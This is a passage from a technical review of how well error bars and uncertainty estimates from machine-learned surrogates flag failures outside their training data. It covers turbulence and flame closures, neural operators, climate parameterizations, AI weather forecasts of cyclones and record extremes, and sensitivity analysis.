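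Uncertainty maps are more informative than these scores. After training on *D* ≥ 0, every method's uncertainty rose in the unfamiliar regime and broadly followed the error, but the ensemble and the variational network were overconfident there. The Gaussian processes had more reliable error bars in that regime but worse miscalibration areas. The miscalibration area pools both regimes, so error bars that are too wide on familiar inputs worsen a method's score even if its error bars are good on unfamiliar ones.

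For models trained on *D* ≤ 0, the largest error was not at the input farthest from the training data. The uncertainty of every method except the ensemble grew with distance, so it was not highest where the error was largest. The ensemble's disagreement followed the pattern of the errors better, which is the study's best argument for ensembles. However, the ensemble was overconfident right at the edge of the training data. Grogan and colleagues suggest that a simulation could switch to a conventional closure wherever the uncertainty is high. A flow that drifts out of the training data crosses that edge first, so the switch might come too late.

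### A flame closure and a gap in its data

Pash and colleagues' closure estimates how quickly small-scale mixing inside a grid cell smooths out differences between burnt and unburnt gas. This rate strongly affects a turbulent flame's behavior. The closure's BNN has ten inputs, all computed from cell averages.

The epistemic variance was about a hundredth of the aleatoric variance. Pash and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from the averaging and the choice of inputs, and little from a lack of data. They also trained a network with two more inputs, including the average reaction rate. The aleatoric uncertainty fell and the epistemic uncertainty rose, as expected when new inputs explain some of the apparent noise.

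The ratio of one to a hundred is less certain than the direction of that change. A standard Gaussian prior gave a larger epistemic uncertainty than the adjustable prior the researchers preferred. They also used variational inference with independent weights, which can underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

The epistemic uncertainty was more useful for finding a weak point in the training set. Both kinds of uncertainty rose with the amount of variation hidden inside a cell. The aleatoric uncertainty then levelled off, but the epistemic uncertainty kept rising up to the highest levels of variation, which suggests that the training set had too few high-variation cases. The likely cause is the sampling method. The researchers kept about one simulation data point in a thousand by drawing evenly from 40 clusters, which later work found removes too many rare points. They recommend collecting more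 high-variation data but did not retrain the network to test this.

### Training points labelled "unknown"

Ordinary training data contain no examples of what an error bar should be outside them. Pash and colleagues made artificial examples as follows:

1. Fit a normalizing flow, a network that estimates probability density, to the training inputs.
2. Scatter points evenly through a box 40% wider than the data in every input.
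3. Discard any point whose estimated density is higher than the lowest density at a real training point.
4. Give each remaining point a random outcome, with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation as the real outcomes.
5. Train the BNN on the real and artificial points together.

(The printed algorithm in the paper has the accept and reject steps the wrong way round. The steps here follow the paper's text.)

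The random outcomes are unrelated to the inputs, so the network's best prediction at the artificial points is zero with a large noise variance. The warning therefore appears as aleatoric uncertainty, although it reflects a lack of data. A modeller could instead label the artificial points with the predictions of a physics-based closure, and the network would then fall back on that closure outside the real training data. Real and artificial points have to be mixed during training. In a one-dimensional demonstration, a network trained first on artificial points and then on real ones lost what it had learned from the artificial ones.

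The artificial points have a drawback, because the same small network must now represent a larger region. As Pash and colleagues added more of them, the predictions on real data moved further from those of a network trained without any, slowly at first and then faster as the number of artificial points approached the 7.9 million real ones. This change is a warning sign of lost accuracy, though not proof of it. The network they went on to use had 10 million artificial points.

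Their detector flags an input as unfamiliar if the predicted mean and spread are close to those of the artificial labels. They tested it on two flames of heptane, a component of petrol. It flagged nothing in the first flame, which was not in the training data, but flagged several areas of the second, which was in the training data and was far more turbulent.

The distance from each point to the nearest real data point supports this result, even though it looks like a mistake. Other flames in the training set already covered the conditions in the first flame, while the thinning had removed rare conditions from the second. Computing those distances took 108 processor-hours, whereas the detector needs only the network's ordinary predictions. Withholding a whole flame therefore does not necessarily test extrapolation, just as withholding all magnesium compounds often did not in the tests on crystals.

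The detector found unfamiliar inputs, but the test could not show whether it catches harmful predictions, because the closure contributes little to the total mixing rate in the flagged areas. The artificial points also include few unusual combinations of ordinary values, which are harder to notice without help. With ten inputs, a box 40% wider in every dimension has about 29 times the volume (1.4¹⁰), so at least 96% of the points lie outside the observed range of some input.

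### A closure for an unseen shape

Eidi, Jigjid and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Kolmogorov–Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures*, tested a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which has an adjustable curve on each connection where an ordinary network has a single weight. Engineers can plot these curves and sometimes replace one with a simple formula. The Bayesian version puts a distribution over the coefficients of the curves, and a second output estimates the noise. The network predicts how unevenly the turbulent fluctuations are spread over directions.

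In the first test, the network learned from flows over hills with four different slopes and predicted the flow over hills with a slope in between. In the second, it learned from flows over hills and a flat plate, then predicted flows over a rounded downward step and through a channel that narrows and widens.

| Measure | New slope, familiar shape | Unseen shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 0.046 | 0.116 |
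| Average stated standard deviation | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Calibration error (average gap between stated and observed coverage) | 0.072 | 0.319 |
| Ranking error in the discard test | 0.115 | 0.665 |

The ranking error compares two ways of discarding predictions, by stated uncertainty and by actual error. It is zero if both give the same curve.

The typical error was about as large as the typical error bar on the familiar shape, and almost three times as large on the unseen shapes. The epistemic uncertainty rose, most where the flow differed most from the training flows, so an engineer could have used a map of it to find the unfamiliar regions. But the total error bar became slightly narrower, presumably because the noise estimate was lower on the new shapes.

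The poor ranking is a more serious problem than the narrow error bars, because rescaling can't correct it. The researchers ranked predictions by total uncertainty. The epistemic part alone might have ranked them better, but they do not report that result. They suspect that treating the coefficients as independent made the epistemic part too small, which fits the theorems about mean-field networks. They suggest training several such networks as an ensemble but have not yet tried it.

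The closure transferred better when the new flow had the same physics. Eidi and colleagues trained a second version to correct the stresses in the wakes of a six-turbine wind farm. On two other six-turbine layouts, its *R*² was 0.87 and 0.85. A version trained on one isolated turbine reached only about 0.4 to 0.7 on the same kind of farm, probably because its training data included no merging wakes.

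They also carried the uncertainty through to the wind speed, which matters more to an engineer than the stresses. They drew many corrections from the posterior and ran the flow simulation once with each. The error in wind speed behind the turbines was 72% lower than in the uncorrected simulation for one layout and 91% lower for the other. The reference speed lay inside the resulting band over much of the rotor's height.

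Two assumptions weaken this result. The closure's inputs came from the detailed reference simulation, which nobody would have for a wind farm still being planned. The width of the band also depends on how far the noise is correlated in space. Independent noise in neighbouring cells would largely cancel out, so the researchers estimated a correlation length from the training farm (600 metres along the wind). They did not test how much other values would change the band.

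### Neural operators

A neural operator can replace an entire simulation, whereas a closure supplies only part of one. It is a network that maps one function to another, such as the initial state of a system to its later states. In the heat equation, ∂*u*/∂*t* = *k* ∂²*u*/∂*x*², for example, *u* is the temperature along a rod and *k* determines how quickly heat spreads. The operator's input could be the initial temperature profile, or the value of *k* at every point, and its output is the temperature at every place and time. Once trained, the operator gives the solution in a single run.

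The most common design is the Fourier neural operator. Each layer splits its input into waves of different lengths, multiplies a limited number of them by learned weights and adds the results together. A second design, the DeepONet, uses one network to compute coefficients from the input function and another to compute the values of basis functions at the requested location. The prediction is the sum of each coefficient times the value of its basis function.

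*Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs* (Mouli, Maddix and colleagues, 2024) tests error bars for Fourier neural operators on equations whose parameters differ from those in the training data. Its heat equation problem is about as easy as such problems get, because the initial temperature is a sine wave and the exact solution is that wave multiplied by e^(−*kt*). The operators learned from 400 solutions with *k* between 1 and 5, and the tests went up to *k* = 8.

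To measure whether the error bars follow the errors, Mouli and colleagues first multiply all of them by one factor, chosen so that 95% of the errors fit inside. They then calculate

(average scaled error bar − average error) / (largest error − average error)

A score near 0 means the error bars are wide only where the prediction errors are large. A score near 1 or above means they are no better than random. The table gives this tracking score and a calibration error, which measures the gap between stated and observed probabilities. Lower is better for both.

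| Method | Tracking score, *k* from 1 to 5 | Tracking score, *k* from 7 to 8 | Calibration error, *k* from 1 to 5 | Calibration error, *k* from 7 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten operators | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| One operator with ten heads | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Single operator with a noise output | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

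All five methods did reasonably well on familiar values of *k*. The last three failed as soon as *k* left the training range, with tracking scores of 0.86 to 1.17 for *k* between 5 and 6. The ensemble's error bars still followed its errors at the largest shift, where its typical error was about 25 times that on familiar values.

However, the ensemble's calibration error nearly tripled. The tracking score can't measure this because it rescales the error bars before comparing them with the errors. The calibration error doesn't show whether the error bars were too wide or too narrow. In the solution that Mouli and colleagues plot for the largest shift, the truth stayed within three standard deviations of the ensemble's prediction, while the other three methods in the plot missed it.

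Mouli and colleagues also looked inside the ensemble to find out why it works. The ten operators have very different weights, and their internal signals differ for every input. For a familiar input, each operator's last layer turns these signals into the same correct answer. The last layers have not learned to do this for unfamiliar inputs, so the differences remain in the predictions.

Ensembles did less well on harder equations. The Stefan problem, which describes melting, has a sharp front that moves through the material. At the largest shift, the ensemble's tracking score was 0.37, compared with 0.50 for the Laplace approximation and 0.54 for dropout. For a sharp front carried along by a faster flow than any in training, the ensemble scored 0.45 and the single operator 0.42, although the single operator's score varied widely between runs.

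### Ten heads on one network

An ensemble's extra computation reduces a neural operator's main advantage over a conventional solver, its speed. Mouli and colleagues therefore designed DiverseNO, a version that needs less computation. It is a single operator with ten output layers, called heads, that share all the earlier layers. Each head makes its own prediction, and the spread of the ten predictions is the uncertainty estimate.

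Heads that share so much tend to agree everywhere, so the training loss rewards them for having different weights:

loss = average prediction error − λ × average squared distance between the weights of two heads

A larger λ pushes the heads further apart. The researchers choose the largest λ that keeps the error on familiar validation cases within 10% of the lowest they can achieve, giving up a little accuracy there to get more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. Unlike the last-layer Laplace approximation, which stays close to one solution, this penalty pushes the heads as far apart as the data allow.

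For the same amount of computation, DiverseNO's mean squared error was 49% to 80% lower than the ensemble's, and its error bars tracked the errors about as well. But on the Stefan problem, its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was about 8,700 on familiar inputs, compared with −7,400 for the ensemble. Some of its predictions on those inputs must have been many standard deviations from the truth. An engineer who needs error bars of the right size therefore still has a reason to use the ensemble.

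Mouli and colleagues also used the error bars to correct the predictions. Many equations conserve a total, such as the amount of heat or fluid, but neural operators often fail to conserve it outside their training data. Suppose an operator predicts 4 units in each of three cells but the total must be 10, so the prediction is 2 too high. If the variances are 1, 1 and 2, the method subtracts 0.5, 0.5 and 1, making the largest change where the uncertainty is greatest.

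This correction tests the error bars in practice, because inaccurate error bars make it change the prediction in the wrong places. It improved accuracy by up to 34% with DiverseNO, but with the single operator's error bars it raised the mean squared error by 1,300% on a small shift in an equation for flow through porous material. Even with good error bars, errors remained high on large shifts in the harder equations, since knowing the correct total gives little information about where the heat or fluid is.

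### Do ensembles of operators hold up?

Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) have since run a much larger test of what an ensemble shows about a single prediction. In *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, they trained about 46,000 operators of several designs, varying the starting weights, the training functions and the points at which the operators received the solutions. All the test functions came from the training distribution, and reference solutions were directly available.

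The ensembles described the average error over many test functions well, but their estimates of how large the error could be for a single function were unreliable. The starting weights often accounted for most of the variation in average error. Ensembles that varied only the starting weights could still understate the uncertainty, as Jiménez and colleagues found for ordinary networks. Mouli and colleagues' ensembles varied only in their starting weights and the randomness of training.

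The two studies are compatible. Mouli and colleagues showed that, after rescaling, an ensemble's error bars can be widest where the errors are largest. Yen and colleagues tried to estimate the size of the error on a given input, which is harder, and ensembles struggled to do this even on familiar inputs.

Researchers have also recently looked for alternatives that need less computation or are better justified. *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026) warns that careless use of dropout can disable units the operator needs, lowering accuracy and making the error bars far too wide. Dropout can thus fail in the opposite direction from the turbulence closure, depending on the dropout rate and where the modeller applies it. *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (2026) proposes leaving a trained operator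 unchanged and fitting a separate uncertainty model to its internal features, which would avoid repeated training.

Prakash and Klasky (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Structure-preserving variational neural fields*. They accept that an ensemble's disagreement can track its errors, but point out that it doesn't measure how far an input is from the training data. They propose a surrogate modelled on Gaussian processes to measure that distance separately. But distance can also mislead, as it did for the turbulence closure trained on *D* ≤ 0.

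Distance and disagreement are therefore better used together. An engineer can use distance to decide whether a case is unfamiliar, and ensemble disagreement to see which parts of the solution are most doubtful. To measure the error, the engineer still has to run the conventional solver on a few of the unfamiliar cases.

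## Do error bars flag failures in climate and weather models?

Researchers check the learned parts of climate models against a conventional simulation of a warmer world. They can check weather forecasts within days, and the hard cases are storms and heatwaves stronger than those in the training data.

### Gravity waves in a warmer climate

Gravity waves are ripples in the atmosphere that form where mountains, thunderstorms or weather fronts disturb the air. They carry momentum upwards and usually slow the winds at the heights where they deposit it. Climate models estimate the drag from most of these waves with a parameterization. In *Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Generalization via Transfer Learning in Data-driven Parameterizations*, Sun, Pahlavan and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to reproduce the existing parameterizations of the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate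 Model. The networks imitate a known formula, as in Grogan and colleagues' turbulence test, so the researchers had the right answer in any climate.

The climate model simulated ten years under pre-industrial conditions and another ten with quadrupled carbon dioxide and seas 4 K warmer. The networks learned from the first six pre-industrial years. Each network receives the winds, temperature and other properties of the air at 70 heights above one point, plus a measure of whatever produces the waves. This measure is the heating from convection for storms and the rate at which the front sharpens for fronts. The network then predicts the drag at each height.

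Only about 8% of the air columns contain waves from storms, and about 8% contain waves from fronts. A network can therefore score well by predicting almost no drag everywhere. To prevent this, the researchers discarded empty columns from the training data until only half of the remaining columns were empty.

Three kinds of network produced error bars, each from 1,000 predictions per input. The first was a BNN trained by variational inference, the second used dropout at a rate of 10%, and the third was a variational autoencoder. In the autoencoder, an encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, each with a Gaussian distribution. A decoder learns to reconstruct the input from random draws of those numbers, and another network predicts the drag from such draws. The autoencoder's weights are fixed, so the spread in its predictions comes from the random draws.

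In the pre-industrial climate, spread was a useful warning of error for all three. Across 60,000 test columns, larger spread went with larger error, and the average spread was 69% to 93% of the typical error, so the predictions were only mildly overconfident. A modeller could have set a threshold and rejected any prediction whose spread exceeded it.

The results for the two kinds of wave differed in the warmer climate. The table gives *R*² for an ordinary network without error bars, and the last column shows the effect of retraining it on one month of data from the warmer climate.

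| Waves | Pre-industrial climate | Warmer climate | Warmer climate, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| From fronts | 0.97 | 0.95 | not needed |
| From convection | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| From convection, strongest 0.1% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

For waves from fronts, the relation between spread and error also held, at least for the BNN and the dropout network. For waves from convection, however, both networks made much larger errors at the same spread than they had in the pre-industrial climate, and Sun and colleagues call them "confidently wrong". A spread threshold chosen in the pre-industrial climate would not have flagged these predictions.

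The autoencoder gave better warning of its errors in the warmer climate. Its spread grew considerably, and its error at a given spread rose less. However, its predictions there were no more accurate than the ordinary network's. This is one test on one problem, and the researchers warn that tuning could change the ranking of the methods.

*Simulating Atmospheric Processes in Earth System Models and Quantifying Uncertainties* (Behrens, Beucler and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in neural-network parameterizations of storms, dropout gave a poorer spread of predictions than either a group of separately trained networks or random changes to a compressed description of the input. The comparison used held-out data but did not test a warmer climate.

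### Finding the input that changed

Sun and colleagues traced the failure with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the training data while allowing for correlations. For an input *x*, it is

√((*x* − *m*)ᵀ S⁻¹ (*x* − *m*))

where *m* is the mean of the training inputs and S is their covariance matrix. With a single variable this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose two variables each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, 1) then has a distance of 1.0, while (1, −1) has a distance of 4.5, because the variables rarely move in opposite directions.

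For each variable, the researchers took the points more than three standard deviations out and averaged their distances in each climate. The table shows the warm-climate average divided by the pre-industrial one.

| Input | Networks for convection | Networks for fronts |
|---|---|---|
| West–east wind | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| South–north wind | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Temperature | 1.19 | 1.50 |
| Source of the waves | 3.62 | 1.10 |

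Convective heating stands out. The drag formula was the same in both climates, so the failure came from unfamiliar inputs. The calculation exposed a problem that the BNN's error bars had missed, and it needs only the inputs from the warmer climate, which any climate model supplies as it runs.

The ratios show which inputs changed, but not whether the change makes the predictions less accurate. The front networks stayed accurate even though temperature shifted more for them than for the convection networks, so a modeller who rejected every network with a ratio of 1.5 would have discarded a good one.

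To repair the convection network, the researchers retrained only its first hidden layer on 30 days of the warm simulation, about 1% of the original amount of data. Overall accuracy nearly returned to its old level. The strongest waves improved less, probably because a month contains few of them. Giving rare, strong waves more weight in the loss raised their *R*² from 0.51 to 0.68. Retraining the last layer instead of the first helped only marginally. This is a problem for last-layer error bars, because they leave out uncertainty in the layer that most needed to change here.

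Retraining requires data from the new climate. A simulation can provide a month of it, but a parameterization trained on observations has no future observations to train on. The results after retraining also measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the BNN's error bars became reliable again.

None of these networks ran inside a climate model, where errors feed back into the next input. Behrens and colleagues did try this, but simulations with their best groups of networks crashed within days. The simulations reached five stable months only after the team left some of the networks' outputs out of the coupling.

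### An ensemble whose spread followed its errors

*Multi-fidelity climate model parameterization for better generalization and extrapolation* (Bhouri, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result. The training data included three months of accurate but slow simulations of today's climate, in which small embedded models resolve the storms. It also included a year from a faster, cruder model with seas 8 K warmer. One network learned to predict the crude model's output, and a second learned to convert that output into the accurate model's. The networks were then tested on a year of accurate simulation with seas 4 K warmer than today's.

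The ensemble had 128 members. Each member is the sum of a trained network and a network with fixed random weights. Where there are data, training makes the first network compensate for the second. Elsewhere, the members' predictions differ because their fixed networks differ.

For the heating that storms cause, the ensemble's average *R*² over all heights was 0.62, and it was the only model tested with a positive *R*² at every height. The spread of its predictions rose with their error, and both were largest in the tropics. This is good evidence that an ensemble's spread can rank its errors in a warmer climate, but this ensemble had already been trained on crude simulations of an even warmer one. Bhouri and colleagues describe the comparison of spread and error only for the ensemble trained on those simulations, so we can't tell how much the fixed random networks helped and how much the warm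 data did.

### Where a weather forecast's spread comes from

A weather forecast can fail because measurements of today's atmosphere are imperfect or because the model is wrong. Forecasters account for measurement errors by running a model from many slightly different starting states. If the forecasts stay close together, small measurement errors have little effect on that model's forecast. The forecasts may all still be wrong, because every run shares the model's errors.

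To estimate the uncertainty that comes from the model itself, a researcher has to vary the model as well as the starting state, for instance by training it several times. The accuracy of the spread among forecasts from different starting states also depends on how accurately the model responds to small changes in those states, which gradient studies examine.

Many recent AI weather models use random numbers inside the network to produce a different forecast on each run. Training fits the resulting spread to the range of outcomes that followed similar states in the past. This spread is closest to aleatoric uncertainty, and it does not directly measure the model's uncertainty about kinds of storms that were absent from its training data.

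### Cyclones withheld from training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) varied both the starting states and the trained model in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, and their forecasts still gave no warning. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. To create one artificially, they took the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual five-point scale.

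For comparison, they trained other versions on all the data and on an equally small set that kept every strong cyclone. They trained each version five times from different random weights. The test covered 20 category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. For each storm, they ran all five copies of a version from 51 starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per version.

For example, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h within a day in 2023. Almost all the forecasts from the two model versions trained on strong cyclones reached a pressure below 970 hPa, the researchers' threshold for category 5. When the model was trained without strong cyclones, all 255 forecasts showed the storm weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster using them would have expected a moderate category 3 storm, with "no signal" that anything was wrong.

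The result was the same for the other storms. No forecast from the restricted version reached the lowest observed pressure. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulated atmosphere had become unstable and was about to break down.

The spread produced by varying the starting state was probably too small, because the researchers had scaled the perturbations down to a tenth of their usual size. Larger perturbations would probably not have fixed the forecasts, though. When the restricted model started from a real state in which the cyclone was already stronger than any in its training data, it weakened the storm towards the range in that data.

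As with the silicon potentials, repeated training doesn't reveal an error that all the versions share. Suppose the five versions predict average pressures of 982, 983, 984, 985 and 986 hPa, and the starting states add a standard deviation of 3 hPa to each. The starting states contribute 9 to the variance and the disagreement between versions contributes 2, so the total standard deviation is 3.3 hPa. If the true pressure is 960 hPa, the mean forecast of 984 hPa is off by 24 hPa, or about seven standard deviations.

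Two other checks would also have missed the failure. One is accuracy on everyday global weather and weak cyclones, where the restricted model was about as accurate as the others. The other is a physical test of whether the wind and the pressure around a cyclone's centre nearly balance, as they do in a real cyclone. Near the centre, this balance failed by a similar amount in the forecasts of the restricted model and the fully trained model.

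The model did learn from strong cyclones in other oceans. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data only for the Western Pacific or only for the North Atlantic, the forecasts for that ocean still reached pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, although they stayed in the training data and have equally low pressures. A different mechanism drives them, so the model needed examples of the same kind of storm.

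The researchers chose FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, because it was practical to train 25 times. They expect newer models to share the weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but none of the work described here repeats the experiment on one.

### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real records. A value counted as a record if it was more extreme than any in the 1979–2017 data for that place and calendar month. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The study compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with the leading European physics-based forecast. Each model gives a single forecast with no error bar.

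The AI models were mostly more accurate on all weather combined, but the physics-based model had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time (the time between the forecast and the event). The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The AI models also tended to err on the same events, so disagreement between them would understate the error.

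Forecasts may also be too mild because a network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C and the record is 40 °C, the best single forecast under squared error is 39 °C. A network that forecasts 39 °C every time this happens never predicts a record, and it is 3 °C too low whenever the record is broken. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the ranking of models depends strongly on the score for this kind of reason. The physics-based model predicts records much more often, so it does better on scores computed only on days when an extreme occurred, while the AI models do better on scores with a heavier penalty for false alarms. The forecasts contain similar amounts of information, and most of the difference comes from miscalibration.

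*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scores how informative each forecast is, regardless of its calibration. GraphCast and Fuxi scored highest in most settings, even at record thresholds.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the comparison on cases where both models predicted a record, and the physics-based model still did better. Its advantage was largest for short forecasts, where few outcomes remain possible and averaging should matter least. Averaging is therefore probably not the whole explanation, but it greatly weakens the case for a hard limit on extrapolation.

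The October 2026 evidence on heat goes against their expectation that AI models forecasting a range of outcomes would have similar trouble, since these learn from the same data. Besides the better scores that Van Velthoven and colleagues found, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* reports that the AI forecasts were better calibrated for extreme heat than the European physics-based ensemble and missed fewer records. This held in every region and at every lead time, and weather station measurements confirmed it. The spread of the AI forecasts has therefore been more trustworthy for record heat than the physics-based ensemble's.

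### A record in one place may be ordinary in another

A local record may still fall within the range of a global model's training data. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a 35 °C day in Siberia can count as extrapolation even if the training data contain many hotter days in Spain.

The best-known example is the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which was about twice the largest amount in the training data for the region. According to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), members of the group behind the cyclone experiment found that the AI models GraphCast and AIFS predicted the rain up to eight days ahead. They call the ability to transfer events from other regions "translocation", and it may work when the training data contain a similar event somewhere else.

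This fits the cyclone experiment, in which the model partly coped with storms missing from one ocean's training data but failed when they were missing from every ocean's. But Dubai is a single event, and a correct forecast of it doesn't show whether the error bars would have flagged a failed transfer. Good results on local records are therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle weather that is new to the whole planet.

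### Does the spread cover a cyclone's strength?

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares three of the latest AI ensembles with the European physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones, using about 50 forecasts per model for each storm. GenCast starts from random noise and refines it into a weather state. FourCastNet 3 adds random perturbations inside the network. FGN combines four separately trained networks, each with learned perturbations, so it is the only one of the three AI models whose spread includes some disagreement between training runs.

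The AI models were better at predicting where a cyclone would go. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data to compare, FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%.

The spread of the forecasts did not make up for this. With 49 forecasts, the true wind should exceed all of them in 2% of cases. For the 2025 storms, the true wind at medium lead times fell above or below all of the FGN or GenCast forecasts too often, especially above. Their ranges were too narrow and too low. The physics-based ensemble had too much spread at short and medium lead times. All three looked well calibrated at long lead times, but by then most of the storms had died out.

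These histograms cover the wind at every point around a storm, so they don't measure coverage of the peak itself. They also understate the problem if the reference winds are too weak. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather on which the AI models mainly trained, is known to underestimate cyclones' peak winds. FGN and GenCast had some further training on sharper data, but their cyclones were still similar in strength to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues don't claim that training on ERA5 caused this. If it did, every member of the ensemble learned the same bias toward weak storms, so disagreement between members can't reveal it.

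The storms had weak winds, but the relationship between wind and central pressure was fairly realistic. In the real atmosphere, lower central pressure goes with stronger wind. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference data. A forecaster could therefore use these ensembles for a cyclone's path and correct their winds separately.

### Letting a physics model supply the numbers

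An AI model with the wrong spread can still help estimate rare events. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how often week-long heatwaves of a given strength occur in France and the US Midwest. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, they trained an AI emulator on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model. PlaSim is fast enough to simulate 50,000 summers for comparison.

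When the emulator simulated 50,000 summers by itself, the average temperature and its variability were wrong. Even its estimates for heatwaves that occur once in a few decades were biased. The researchers then ran 400 PlaSim simulations and used the emulator only to predict which were heading for a heatwave. At regular intervals they copied those simulations and stopped the others, keeping track of the probabilities. This gave accurate frequencies for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, and was about a hundred times faster for some of the rarest.

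The emulator only had to rank the simulations roughly correctly, and PlaSim supplied the temperatures. The frequencies are correct for PlaSim's climate, but Lancelin and colleagues did not test how closely that climate matches the real one.

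## What does sensitivity analysis measure in a learned model?

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects a model's output. A shift in an input does little harm if the output hardly depends on that input. This could explain why the front networks in the gravity-wave study stayed accurate, even though the temperature inputs shifted most for those networks.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's predictions change as its inputs change, whereas an error bar estimates how far a prediction may be from the truth. A model that returns 5 for every input has zero sensitivity, but its predictions may all be wrong. High sensitivity is appropriate if the real system responds just as strongly. An analyst can compute sensitivities without any true values, but the results then describe the model, which may differ from the real system.

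### Derivatives at one point

Local methods measure the effect of a small change around one chosen input. The basic quantity is the partial derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when only *x*ᵢ changes. Take the function

*f* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₁*x*₃

Its partial derivatives are 1 + 3*x*₃, 2 and 3*x*₁. They equal 1, 2 and 0 at the point (0, 0, 0), where changing *x*₃ alone has no effect, and 4, 2 and 3 at (1, 0, 1), where it does. For a model with several outputs, the Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input.

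Software computes a network's Jacobian by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every operation in the network. The result is exact apart from rounding. By working backwards from one output, the software gets that output's derivatives with respect to all the inputs at once, which makes the method practical even for weather models with millions of inputs.

A finite difference is an independent check that needs only ordinary runs of the model:

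∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ [*f*(*x*ᵢ + *h*) − *f*(*x*ᵢ − *h*)] / (2*h*)

For *x*³ at *x* = 1, where the true slope is 3, a step of *h* = 0.5 gives 3.25 and a step of 0.1 gives 3.01. But very small steps magnify errors in the output. If a simulation's output is accurate only to 0.001, a step of 0.001 can put the slope off by 1.

Running this check on the network shows only that the differentiation code works. To find out whether the network has learned the right slope, the analyst has to differentiate the original system. *Derivative-Informed Training of Neural Operators On-the-Fly via Sketched Tangent Consistency* (2026) does this for neural operators by solving an extra equation for how the true solution responds to a small change in the input. *Polynomial neural surrogates for designing photonic quantum experiments* (2026) compares the surrogate's sensitivities with those from an exact formula. The two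 matched closely when averaged over 1,000 sampled designs.

### Accurate values with wrong slopes

Many surrogates approximate slopes less accurately than values, because ordinary training penalises only errors in the values. Suppose a ReLU network fits *x*² with straight segments 0.1 wide that meet the curve at their ends. Its values are never off by more than 0.0025, but its slope is off by as much as 0.1, and its second derivative is 0 inside every segment, where the true value is 2. Automatic differentiation computes the network's exact derivatives, so it reproduces these errors.

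Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, relate the three kinds of error by a classical inequality:

(gradient error)² ≤ (value error) × (second-derivative error)

Each error is a root-mean-square average. With a value error of 0.0001 and a second-derivative error of 1, the inequality allows a gradient error of up to 0.01, a hundred times the value error. The inequality strictly applies to functions on an unbounded space, but its limit was also a good estimate of the gradient error on the bounded ranges tested. Of 360 fits to 120 physics formulas, 356 had a gradient error within a factor of two of the limit. On one smooth formula with three inputs, a Gaussian process had relative errors of 0.03% in its values, 0.25% in its gradients and 1.2% in its second derivatives.

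The test points in that study came from the same ranges as the training data, but *Neural Network Surrogates for Free Energy Computation of Complex Chemical Systems* (2025) reports that a network's Jacobian was inaccurate in unfamiliar regions where the true function changes steeply. One remedy is to train the network on derivatives as well as outputs. *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (2026) adds a penalty for any mismatch between the operator's Jacobian and the solver's. This requires a solver that can supply derivatives.

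### Screening many inputs

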